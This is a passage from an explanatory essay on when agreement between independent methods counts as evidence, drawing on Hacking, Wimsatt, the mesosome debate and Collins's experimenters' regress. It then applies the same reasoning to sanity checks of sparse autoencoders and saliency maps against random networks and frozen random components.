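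*The Equivalence Between Unit-Cell Twinning and Tiling in Icosahedral Quasicrystals* revives the twinning claim in a different form. It accepts that nobody has detected twin boundaries in quasicrystals, and places the twinning at the scale of the unit cell. In 1985, Shechtman, Gratias and Cahn had considered twins too small for their microscope to resolve, and remarked that "the concept will have acquired a new meaning". If twinning at this scale is equivalent to a quasiperiodic tiling, both descriptions put the atoms in the same places, and no measurement could distinguish them.

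## What agreement between methods proves

A second laboratory reproduced Shechtman's diffraction pattern without settling whether it came from a quasicrystal or from twinned crystals. Microscopists using two different fixatives wrongly agreed that mesosomes were real. But astronomers accept that fast radio bursts are real largely because several telescopes have detected them. Since the early 1980s, philosophers have tried to explain when agreement is good evidence, often using the mesosome as a test case.

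### The argument from coincidence

*Microscopes*, a chapter of the philosopher Ian Hacking's 1983 book, describes an experiment on blood platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot. Under a low-power electron microscope, small dots appear in platelets. Biologists call them dense bodies because they stand out without any stain. The dots might have been part of the platelet or an artifact of the microscope. Hacking's teacher, Richard Skaer, expected to prove they were artifacts.

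For the test, the experimenters used slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, so they could find the same part of a slice again. They photographed the slices with the electron microscope, chose those with striking patterns of dots, and treated them with a fluorescent stain. They then photographed the stained slices with a fluorescence microscope, which forms its picture from light the stain gives off. The dots were in the same places in both sets of pictures, and within five minutes Skaer knew he had been wrong.

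Hacking argues that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if two such different physical processes kept producing the same arrangement of dots when the dots were not in the specimen. The coincidence is so unlikely because the dots match in position. It would mean much less if each microscope had shown some dots somewhere. Suppose a slice has 50 possible positions for dots and the electron microscope shows five dots. If the other microscope produced five false dots at random, they would land in the same five positions about once in 2.1 million attempts.

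However, both microscopes imaged the same slices. If cutting the platelets had created the dots, both would have shown them in the same places, much as the Greenwich schoolboys drew the same false canals because they were all copying the same disc. Hacking rightly concludes only that the dense bodies are not an artifact of the electron microscope.

He also says that agreement between microscopes is an excellent but not conclusive reason to believe in a structure. He compares it to seeing dark patches on a hot road. If they stay in the same place when we look from several directions, we conclude that they are puddles and not the familiar illusion, but we may still be wrong. Biologists have other reasons to trust microscopes. They can push a fine glass needle into part of a cell and watch the fluid come out, and check whether a structure has its own chemistry.

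One objection is that we need a theory of light and electrons to know that two microscopes are different, so the argument assumes some of the physics it seems not to need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but concludes that the argument still works. That seems right, because the physics of the microscopes does not depend on what platelets contain, so an error about platelets would not make electrons and fluorescent light behave alike.

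### Robustness and its failures

Philosophers usually call a result robust when it survives this kind of comparison. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt 1981) took the term from the biologist Richard Levins and applied it to measurements, mathematical models and everyday perception. A table seems real partly because its edges are in the same place whether we look at it or touch it. Wimsatt's procedure is to collect several independent ways of reaching a result, look for what stays the same, find out how far the agreement extends, and explain where it fails.

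He supports this with a calculation. If each step of an argument has a probability p of being wrong, and the errors are independent, an argument with m steps has a probability (1 − p)^m of containing no error. This probability falls with each added step, and with ten steps and a 5% chance of error at each, it is only about 60%. Having three separate arguments of this kind makes their shared conclusion safer, because if their errors are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.4³, or about 6%.

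Wimsatt warns that people often wrongly assume their methods are independent, which produces an illusion of robustness. His main example comes from evolutionary biology. Group selection is the idea that some groups of organisms outlast or outbreed others because of traits their members share. By the late 1970s biologists, some sympathetic to the idea and some sceptical, had built a dozen mathematical models of it, and almost all predicted that it would rarely matter. Michael Wade then tested group selection on flour beetles in the laboratory and found that it could outweigh selection between individuals.

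Wade re-examined the models and found five common assumptions, all biologically unrealistic and all unfavourable to group selection. Every model included at least three of them, and five models included all five. The models therefore agreed largely because of these shared assumptions. The modellers who were sympathetic to group selection had no wish to conclude against it, so exposing the problem required comparing the assumptions rather than looking for bias among the modellers.

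Disagreement can also mislead. Wimsatt describes how engineers cleaned up pictures of Mars by combining many images, which averages out random noise and strengthens real features. But Deimos, one of Mars's two moons, was in a different place in each picture, so the processing removed it as noise. The engineers knew that Deimos was there and could adjust the program to find it. If they hadn't known, they would have discarded a real moon by keeping only what the pictures agreed on.

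Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*, ask for methods that are "at least partially" independent. This requirement is realistic, since two experiments nearly always have something in common, but it does not specify how much a shared fault can weaken the evidence.

### The arithmetic of a shared error

Suppose n methods each have a false positive rate a, and their errors are independent. If the phenomenon is absent, the probability that all of them report it is

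aⁿ

With three methods and a rate of 0.1, this is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001.

Now suppose there is also a fault that affects every method at once, such as a chemical used on all the specimens, and that it misleads all of them with probability s. If that happens, all the methods are wrong together. If it does not, which has probability 1 − s, they can still all be wrong through their separate faults. The total is

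s + (1 − s)aⁿ

If the chance of a shared error, s, is 0.05, the probability that three methods falsely agree is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051. That is about 51 times the probability of 0.001 when s = 0.

| Number of methods | No shared error | 5% chance of a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0595 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0510 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0501 |

The last column can never fall below 0.05, however many methods we add. Suppose we initially gave the phenomenon a 10% chance of being real, and every method would certainly detect it if it were. With no shared error, agreement between three methods raises that probability to 99%. With the shared error, it reaches only 69%, and a fourth method of the same kind leaves it at 69%. But if the shared fault cannot affect the fourth method, the probability rises to 96%, even though that method has the same 10% false positive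 rate as the others.

This is why microbiologists learned more from freezing bacteria without fixing them than from trying another fixative. It is also why a rather poor method can be worth using if it fails for different reasons from the other methods.

Scientists rarely know the value of s in the formula. In 1965, for example, nobody could have said how likely it was that chemical fixation folds membranes. But even a rough guess is useful, because the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/s. If someone thought there was a one in five chance that fixation was responsible, pictures of fixed cells, however many there were, should have multiplied their odds that the folds were real by no more than five.

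### Checks on a single instrument

Sometimes only one kind of instrument can make an observation. Allan Franklin, who has written widely on the history and philosophy of physics, therefore added other strategies to Hacking's. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes these strategies, which include testing the apparatus on a known phenomenon, checking that it shows an expected artifact (such as the lines of the oil in an infrared spectrum), and calculating how often chance alone would produce the result.

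Another strategy is to rule out every plausible source of error. When scientists reported electric discharges in Saturn's rings, recorded by both Voyager 1 and Voyager 2, they argued that faults in the radio link, the spacecraft's surroundings, lightning and dust could not have produced the signals. This kind of argument can fail if the list of alternatives is incomplete. Astronomers considered many sources for the perytons before anyone tested whether opening a microwave oven door early could produce them.

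Results can sometimes show that an instrument is working. Galileo's telescope was crude enough to produce false spots of light near Jupiter, but false spots would hardly have been eclipsed or followed the law relating an orbit's size to its period. Similarly, the dispersion of fast radio bursts generally increases with the distance of their host galaxies, which supports the conclusion that the bursts are real.

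Franklin also counts agreement with a well-supported theory of the phenomenon as evidence that a result is real. Physicists searching for the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force, expected a mass of 82 GeV, give or take 2.4 (GeV is a unit of mass in particle physics). Two experiments found about 81 and 80 GeV. The uncertainties were 5 GeV or more, so an unrelated effect might have fallen in that range by chance, but the collisions also had other features that the theory predicted. This kind of check can mislead because the theory may be wrong. Crystallographers who judged Shechtman's alloy this way relied on a theory that ruled out the structure it actually had.

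Some instruments, such as radio telescopes, are also supported by a well-tested theory of how they work. Franklin does not claim that any one strategy, or any fixed combination, guarantees a correct result. Physicists use as many strategies as they conveniently can.

### The dispute over the mesosome

In 1993, the historian of science Nicolas Rasmussen used the mesosome to argue against robustness. Sylvia Culp's *Defending Robustness* (1994) summarises his argument before replying to it. For 15 years, electron microscopists prepared bacteria by a variety of techniques and took the pictures as evidence for mesosomes. They then decided that the preparation had produced the mesosomes. Rasmussen therefore argued that robustness had led them to the wrong answer. He also thought that they had not really used it to choose between conflicting observations, and had instead judged experiments by their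 results.

Higgins and Daneo-Moore, for example, saw many mesosomes in fixed cells and almost none in cells frozen directly, and they took the preparation that showed mesosomes to be the one that was working properly. A sceptic could have concluded from the same counts that the fixative had produced the mesosomes. Counting how many methods agreed would not have settled which interpretation was right.

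Culp replied that, on a more complete reading of the research, the more robust body of data did not in the end support the mesosome. She argued that microscopists did use robustness and were right to do so. Her argument is convincing if we compare the techniques, because most of those that supported the mesosome began with chemical fixation, while the evidence against it came from two different ways of examining unfixed cells.

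But Culp's defence works better for 1983 than for 1965. A microscopist who applied robustness in 1965 would have accepted the mesosome, because nobody had yet shown that fixation was suspect. Robustness gives the right answer here only after someone has found the error the methods share, and agreement between the methods doesn't help to find it.

Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, rejected Culp's reading and doubted that robustness has much value. He thought microbiologists had used what he called reliable process reasoning, meaning that they decided which experimental process was reliable and believed what it showed. Dubochet's frozen sections fit this description well. They showed the cell membrane so clearly that any mesosome would have been visible, and that argument does not depend on agreement with a second method.

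A second method was still useful because the frozen cells of Higgins and Daneo-Moore removed a doubt about the glucose that Dubochet's group had used. Freezing also needs separate evidence that it is reliable, such as the yeast cells that still grew after thawing.

*Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology* (Hudson, 2003) reports that Rasmussen returned to the subject in 2001 and attacked philosophers who try to draw general rules of method from the history of science. Rasmussen argued that the methods microbiologists used on the mesosome had kept changing, and that all experimental work shows the same "methodological flux". Hudson went back to the same research papers and found one method throughout, which he calls reliable process reasoning.

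The best support for Rasmussen is that microbiologists' arguments did vary. Nanninga described mesosomes from freeze-etched cells in 1968 and used the same technique against them three years later. Higgins and Daneo-Moore argued in 1972 that mesosomes must be real because a drug changed their size, and two years later relied on a theory about the path of cracks. Hudson has a better case if we look at what people did in the laboratory. Nanninga, Higgins and Daneo-Moore, and Dubochet's group all compared fixed cells with unfixed ones. But this comparison is a control, and Culp could claim it for robustness as easily as Hudson claims it for reliable processes.

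Hudson later expanded his case into a book, *Seeing Things*. In a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Jacob Stegenga objects that Hudson treats methods as either reliable or not, and would have scientists ignore all but the best one. Stegenga imagines one small randomized trial in which a drug reduces the risk of death by 2%, and ten large studies of a less trusted kind in which it increases the risk by 1%. A doctor should not ignore the ten studies. This is a good objection, but if all ten had the same bias, the doctor should not count them as ten separate pieces of evidence.

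Hudson also complains that nobody has said clearly what independence means. The philosopher Elliott Sober calls two witnesses independent if, once we know whether the event happened, we learn nothing more about what one will say by hearing the other. Hudson replied that by this standard a single witness would be independent of herself, so hearing her twice would be as good as hearing two people. Stegenga shows that this is wrong. If the event happened, she might have an 80% chance of reporting it, but once we also know that she reported it, that chance is 100%. Her report is not independent of itself, so repeating it adds no evidence.

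Stegenga and Hudson also disagree about what agreement should support. Hudson mostly treats it as a reason to trust the methods, while Stegenga says scientists want to know whether the phenomenon is real. *Robustness analysis versus reliable process reasoning* (2014), another review of the book, likewise defines robustness analysis as a way to make a hypothesis more probable. The difference is small for the mesosome, since anyone who trusted the fixatives more because they agreed would also have been more confident that the mesosome was real.

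Stegenga concludes that robustness is useful but fallible, and that the mesosome shows this. I would be a little more specific. The agreement among fixed cells was weak evidence, for the reasons Culp gives. Microbiologists discovered this by doubting one process, as Hudson describes, and until then they were in the position Rasmussen describes.

### The experimenters' regress

Rasmussen had compared the mesosome research to the experimenters' regress, a problem named and made famous by the sociologist Harry Collins. Scientists recognise a good instrument by its correct results, but they accept results as correct because a good instrument produced them. If the phenomenon is new, nobody knows what the correct results are, so the reasoning is circular. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, writes that on Collins's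 view the circle ends through an agreement "essentially external to experimental procedures", which scientists' careers and social interests help to decide.

Collins's main example was Joseph Weber, an American physicist who reported detecting gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space that moving masses produce. Six other experiments found none. Collins argued that physicists could not reject Weber's claim on experimental grounds alone, because the six were not exact copies of his experiment and nobody knew what a working detector should show.

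Franklin's answer is calibration, or testing an instrument on a case where the right result is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how Weber's critics sent sound pulses of known energy into their detectors and found them in the data, though neither they nor Weber could find such pulses with his method of analysis. Collins replied that a sound pulse is only a substitute for a gravitational wave, so detecting one does not show that the instrument would detect the other. The critics had partly dealt with this objection. They had searched for long pulses, since real waves might have come in longer pulses than expected, and had also tried Weber's analysis on their own data, but still found nothing.

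Weber's evidence, that two detectors had responded at the same moment, had another problem. He once reported such coincidences between recordings that had actually been made four hours apart. No passing wave could have caused them, so his method could find coincidences where there were none. We can see this without knowing what a gravitational wave looks like in a detector. Physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015 with far more sensitive instruments, but that did not confirm Weber's results.

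Calibration on known cases therefore tests both whether the instrument can detect a known positive, such as the sound pulse, and how often it reports something that is absent from a known negative, such as the mismatched recordings. Collins's objection is much stronger against known positives, because they have to resemble the unknown phenomenon, while known negatives only have to lack it.

Calibration can still go wrong if experimenters keep adjusting an instrument until it gives the answer they want. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the electron's gyromagnetic ratio, a magnetic property, and stopped looking for errors when they got 1, the value their model predicted. Other physicists repeated the measurement many times and settled on a different value.

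Giacomo Morpurgo's search for free quarks is less worrying than the experiment by Einstein and de Haas, who used the disputed value itself to decide that they had finished. If quarks could exist alone, some objects should carry a third or two-thirds of an electron's charge. Morpurgo's apparatus at first gave charges of every size, but after he moved two plates farther apart, he found only whole multiples of the electron's charge. The sociologist Andrew Pickering rightly describes this as an adjustment of the apparatus and theory to each other. But neither the theory with fractional charges nor the one without them predicted charges of every size, so Morpurgo could recognise the fault without assuming whether free quarks exist.

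### N-rays and perytons

N-rays illustrate the regress well, because Blondlot's supporters judged observers by whether they saw the rays. The many confirming papers did not strengthen the case, since most relied on people judging faint lights by eye and were therefore likely to share an error.

Nobody could calibrate an N-ray detector on a known source of N-rays, because the existence of any source was in dispute. Blondlot's thermopile responded to a candle but not to N-rays, yet he did not take this as evidence against them. The case illustrates Collins's objection, since a candle is a poor substitute for a ray with unknown properties.

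Wood avoided the problem by testing the observers on their own claim that they could see the effect of a hand in the beam, so he did not need to know what N-rays were or what a competent observer should see. A detector that gives the same readings whether or not the supposed cause is present has a likelihood ratio of 1, even if scientists agree that it is a good detector. Blondlot could also have calibrated his observers by slightly changing a spot's brightness with ordinary light and asking them to say, without any clues, when it changed.

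Perytons posed nearly the opposite problem, because the Parkes telescope was recording them quite accurately when astronomers were unsure what they were. A radio astronomer can check a telescope on pulsars, neutron stars whose regular pulses have a known dispersion. Passing this test shows that the receiver measures a sweep in frequency correctly, but not how often something on Earth produces a similar sweep.

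Astronomers lacked a known negative, a signal that looked dispersed but definitely did not come from space. The oven test gave them one, because the researchers knew the oven had produced the signal, whatever its apparent dispersion measure.

Calibration could not establish that the Lorimer burst was real, but robustness was more useful. Astronomers did not have to agree that Parkes was a good instrument for detecting bursts, because Arecibo and then the Very Large Array detected other bursts without it. Both sides also knew what evidence would help, so the argument did not have to go on until one side gave up, as we would expect if Collins's circle were unavoidable. Burke-Spolaor and her colleagues, who had cast the most doubt on the burst, said themselves that arrays of telescopes would be needed.

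### Who decides what is an artifact

Collins is right that people help decide what counts as a good result. Work by Carl Craver and Talia Dan-Cohen helps to separate that decision from the question of what caused the result. Their university, WashU, reports that the project grew out of a dispute between scientists and reviewers, who suspected for months that the main result of the scientists' paper was an artifact. Dan-Cohen wanted to know who gets to decide such a question, and asked a philosophy reading group for the standard definition of an artifact, but there wasn't one.

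Under the definition they went on to propose, researchers choose what they want to learn, but whether the data are suitable for learning it depends on causes that agreement can't change. Microbiologists who fixed bacteria in osmium could ask about fixed cells, and the folds were a good result for that question. But agreeing to trust the same pictures could not make them good evidence about living cells.

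When several methods give the same detailed result, their agreement probably has a common cause, but that cause may be in the living cell, the fixative or the observer's eye. Hacking's two microscopes showed that the dots were in the slices. The two fixatives correctly showed that the folds were in the fixed cells, but not that they were in living cells.

Craver draws a broader conclusion about scientific realism, the view that science can tell us about things we cannot observe directly. According to Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, a theory need only be right about what we can observe. Craver argues that this view cannot explain why scientists care about artifacts, because scientists who try to avoid them are demanding "epistemic contact with reality". A rule that bacteria show folds after osmium fixation would correctly predict the micrographs of fixed cells, yet microbiologists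 still wanted to know whether the folds were there before the osmium.

An empiricist could reply that if mesosomes were real, they should have appeared in frozen sections, and they didn't. On this view, microbiologists gave up the mesosome simply because it no longer fitted what they could see. That works well enough for 1983, when frozen sections existed. If every available preparation had needed a fixative, the pictures would have fitted equally well whether mesosomes were real or the fixative produced them, but microbiologists would still have had good reason to look for a way to prepare cells without one.

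## Sparse autoencoders tested against random networks and random directions

Networks with random weights are an easy control for people who study neural networks. Researchers have recently used them to test sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features in language models. On the usual scores, autoencoders trained on random networks often did about as well as those trained on real ones, and so did some autoencoders with random parts. Other measurements showed a difference.

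### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it has a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed reason, called superposition, is that the network represents more features than it has numbers, by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. The activation vector x is then a sum

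x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

where the f's are the directions of the features and most of the amounts a are zero.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions and amounts from a large number of activation vectors. It usually has many more latents than x has numbers, often 16 to 64 times as many. Its encoder calculates a value for each latent:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each latent has its own row of weights in W_enc, which works as a direction. The encoder measures how far x points in that direction and adds a constant, and the function σ then sets low results to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation vector from the latents that remain:

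x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here each latent has a second direction, a column of W_dec. The decoder multiplies this direction by the latent's value and adds up the results for all the latents. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The squared difference is the reconstruction error, and the sum is a penalty for using latents. If λ is 0.1, a latent with a value of 2 adds 0.2 to the loss, so using it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.2. Some designs limit the number of active latents instead. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest values for each token. BatchTopK does the same across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

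The loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few latents. A latent can help with this even if it doesn't match any feature the network uses.

### Four ways to score the latents

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers judge autoencoders indirectly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues used four common scores in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

Explained variance measures how well a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activation vectors. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the average squared distance of the vectors from their mean. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0.

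Automated interpretability measures how well a short description predicts when a latent is active. One language model reads up to 15 passages that activate the latent strongly and writes a description, such as "sentiment terms". A second model receives the description and 100 passages, half of which activate the latent, and predicts which ones do. The score is its accuracy, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

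Sparse probing starts from a known concept, such as whether a product review is favourable. The researchers find the latent whose average activity differs most between examples with and without the concept, and train a simple classifier on that latent alone. Random guessing would again score 0.5.

Causal editing tests whether changing latents changes what the model writes. The researchers take the latents for "Paris", replace some of their values with those for "Tokyo", and put the decoded result back into the network. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves the others alone. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail completely at the first and succeed completely at the second.

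Interpretability and probing depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Explained variance and editing also depend on the decoder.

### Saliency maps of random image classifiers

Researchers were testing interpretability tools on random networks before sparse autoencoders became popular. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. The simplest is the gradient, which measures how much the classifier's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation is similar but discards negative values as it works backward through the network, which gives a cleaner picture.

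"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized the layers of Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, one by one from output to input. The gradient maps changed, as they should have, but the maps from guided backpropagation barely changed, even when every layer was random. Similarly, Blondlot kept reporting the spectrum in the same place after Wood had removed his prism.

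In another test, they shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a handwritten 0 might be labelled 7, and trained networks to memorize more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks were no more accurate than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a digit, as if those strokes had determined the network's answer.

Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the maps that failed these tests resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in an image without a trained network. They showed that a single layer of small random filters can produce the same effect. The filters respond the same way at every pixel in a uniform area of the image but differently at an edge, so the edges stand out on the map.

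Two other kinds of map multiply the gradient by the image, exactly or approximately. The image was still visible in them after randomization, so someone judging by eye could easily have accepted them, even though their positive and negative values no longer matched those of the original maps.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that nobody has a set of correct saliency maps to compare against. This matters because even random filters respond to edges, so similar maps of a trained and a random network could both be accurate. But a map that looks the same before and after training doesn't help show what the network learned.

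### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this kind of test to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each model, which differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the network:

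| Version | Weights of the layers | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Random, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones | Random, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | Random, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones | Trained |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
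| Control | Trained | New random noise every time a token appears |

In the re-randomized and step 0 versions, a token such as "papers" always enters the network as the same vector, even if that vector is random, while in the control it enters as a different vector each time.

A language model described 100 randomly chosen latents from each autoencoder. The descriptions were then tested by fuzzing, in which a model is given passages with certain tokens marked and predicts from the description whether those are the tokens that activate the latent. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

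In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. Explained variance showed a similar pattern. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models. This is consistent with an earlier Anthropic study, which found that interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

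Heap and colleagues expected the latents themselves to differ, so they also measured the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens, which is zero if the latent responds to only one token and rises as its activity spreads over more. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't show this rise. Some latents in the trained models responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. In the random models, a latent's description usually became less accurate as its activity spread over more tokens.

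The printed examples show the same difference. In the random models, one latent responds to "papers", another to "trainers" and another to "small". In the trained model, a latent in layer 8 responds to words in phrases about economic development. Trained models also have simple latents, including one in the first layer that responds to "Security".

A description can also be badly wrong. One latent in a random network responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described the latent as responding to nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something. If this latent had come from a trained network, a researcher who read only the description might have thought the network had a concept of authority.

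### Structure that survives random weights

Heap and colleagues suggest that the random networks score well because they preserve structure in the text. Suppose the vectors entering a layer are sparse sums of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z holds the amounts. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

The directions are now the columns of WD, but the amounts in z are unchanged, so they are just as sparse. If one entry in z was active only for the word "papers", it still is. An autoencoder can find this latent after the random layer, but the latent describes the input rather than anything the network learned to compute.

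Real layers also contain steps other than simple multiplication, so this argument doesn't fully cover them. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random networks and found that the output was still easy to write as a sparse sum. This was true even when the input was random noise with no sparse structure, so random networks may create some of the structure as well as preserve it. They did not determine which effect matters more in Pythia.

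The control supports their explanation. It kept the trained weights but broke the connection between tokens and vectors, and the interpretability scores fell almost to chance. The scores stayed high in the random networks, which kept that connection but had no trained weights. The scores therefore seem to depend much more on the text than on what the network learned. However, the trained layers in the control were processing noise, which they had never seen in training, so we can't expect their learned computation to work normally.

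*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux and colleagues, uses a different kind of test that gives an idea of how much information can survive random layers. They trained a linear probe, a simple weighted sum, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations for their names. The probe explained about 45% of the variation in position from the embeddings alone, and still about 38% after the embeddings had passed through all the random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end, but the probe could have found much of the geography before the first layer. The embeddings had been trained, so the model had learned that geography, but not in the layers under study.

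Similarly, probes could identify parts of speech from every layer of BERT, but only the middle layers did significantly better than random versions of the network. The other layers may still contain this information, since a word's part of speech can often be predicted from the word alone.

If this explanation is right, random networks should do worse when useful concepts are not tied to particular tokens. Heap and colleagues mention an earlier study of transformers trained on chess games, in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A knight fork, where one knight attacks two pieces, depends on the whole position, so an autoencoder can't find it by recognising a single move.

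### A test with 3,200 known features

Random networks can show whether a score depends on training, but not how many true features an autoencoder finds. To measure that, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data whose true features they knew. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each data vector was the sum of about 20 of them in varying amounts. They counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it (an angle of less than 37 degrees).

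In the more realistic version of the data, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four autoencoder designs tested explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which arranges latents in a hierarchy) recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. Two autoencoders can therefore reconstruct the data about equally well even when one has found roughly five times as many features as the other.

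The features the autoencoders found were nearly all among the most common ones, which helps explain why reconstruction was so good when recovery was so low. With the feature frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of feature activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An autoencoder that misses the rare features therefore loses very little explained variance. Someone looking for a rare but dangerous feature in a real model could easily miss it even if the autoencoder's overall score were high.

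When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit for each token leaves less room for alternative solutions.

These results depend on the number of features per dimension, which was 32 in the 3,200-feature test. Heap and colleagues used two per dimension (512 features in 256 dimensions), and their autoencoders recovered the features almost perfectly when the penalty λ was in the right range. Nobody knows this ratio for language models, so the figure of 7 to 9% is not an estimate for real models. The features in the 3,200-feature test were also independent of each other, unlike many concepts in language. When Korznikov and colleagues tried artificial data with correlated features, TopK again came closest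 to the true directions.

### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations, mainly from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, where each autoencoder had 73,728 latents. They kept the trained network and made parts of the autoencoder random:

- Frozen Decoder: each latent has a random decoder direction that never changes, while training adjusts the encoder.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder: each decoder direction starts at random and can change during training, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
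- Frozen Encoder: each latent has a random encoder direction that never changes, while training adjusts its threshold and the decoder.

The soft-frozen version came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of training, an autoencoder had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its decoder directions were still close to their starting points.

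In their summary, the frozen versions come very close to the fully trained autoencoder, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But these figures do not all come from the same frozen version. The full results for BatchTopK, with about 160 active latents per token, are less even:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
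|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 for probing came from the Frozen Decoder, which scored 0.554 at editing, not far above the 0.5 for doing nothing. The 0.73 for editing came from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which did worse at probing. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons for each score, across three layers in two models. The trained autoencoder was significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20, and it had higher explained variance in all 30. The researchers had only three training runs of each kind, so they could easily have missed small differences.

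Some other near ties are also less informative than they look. In a later layer of Gemma, the fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.512 for editing and the frozen versions scored 0.491 to 0.509. An edit that did nothing would score close to this, so these results mostly show that editing didn't work well at that layer.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is the strongest baseline, but its directions are far from random after training. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given feature, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. Training must keep each direction's cosine similarity to its starting point at 0.8 or above, which still lets it turn the direction by up to 37 degrees, enough to raise the similarity to the feature to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of matching a given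 feature closely, but a latent could be useful without such a close match.

Tighter limits lowered the editing score, from 0.728 at a required similarity of 0.8 to 0.712 at 0.9 and 0.681 at 0.95. When the directions could not move at all, the score was 0.562. Only this last drop is large compared with the variation between runs. This suggests that a small amount of learning in the decoder is enough for most of the editing score, but that some learning is necessary.

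### What each control randomizes

Heap and colleagues randomized the network being studied, while Korznikov and colleagues froze part of the autoencoder at random values. A random Pythia network has no learned computation, but an autoencoder can still learn from the patterns in the text. If its latents score high, then a high score doesn't require the network to have learned anything. With the frozen autoencoders, the activations still contain everything Gemma learned, so a high score shows only that the frozen part didn't need training to reach it. The frozen autoencoders therefore can't show that Gemma has no meaningful features, nor can the random networks show that autoencoders fail to learn from trained ones.

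It also matters whether the score measures the random part. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a latent is active. With a Frozen Decoder, the encoder can still learn this, so the good probing score is not very surprising. The Soft-Frozen Decoder, which scored about as well for interpretability as the fully trained version, also has a trained encoder.

The Frozen Encoder is a better test of these two scores. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, while the average for the fully trained version was 0.90, so this score did separate learned activity patterns from random ones. The difference in probing was smaller. The Frozen Encoder scored 0.638, which keeps roughly 60% of the trained version's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues say this is because some of the tens of thousands of random latents will match a concept by chance.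 Gemma itself probably contributes too, because if its activations separate good reviews from bad ones, some random directions will pick up part of that separation.

### Whether a near tie discredits the latents

Some interpretability researchers attributed Heap and colleagues' result to the score. *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion, includes the argument that latents for single tokens are the easiest to describe, because a language model can easily predict when "activates on this token" will be true. A random network has many such latents, so its average score is high. One participant offered to bet that the latents of random networks were much worse than those of real ones.

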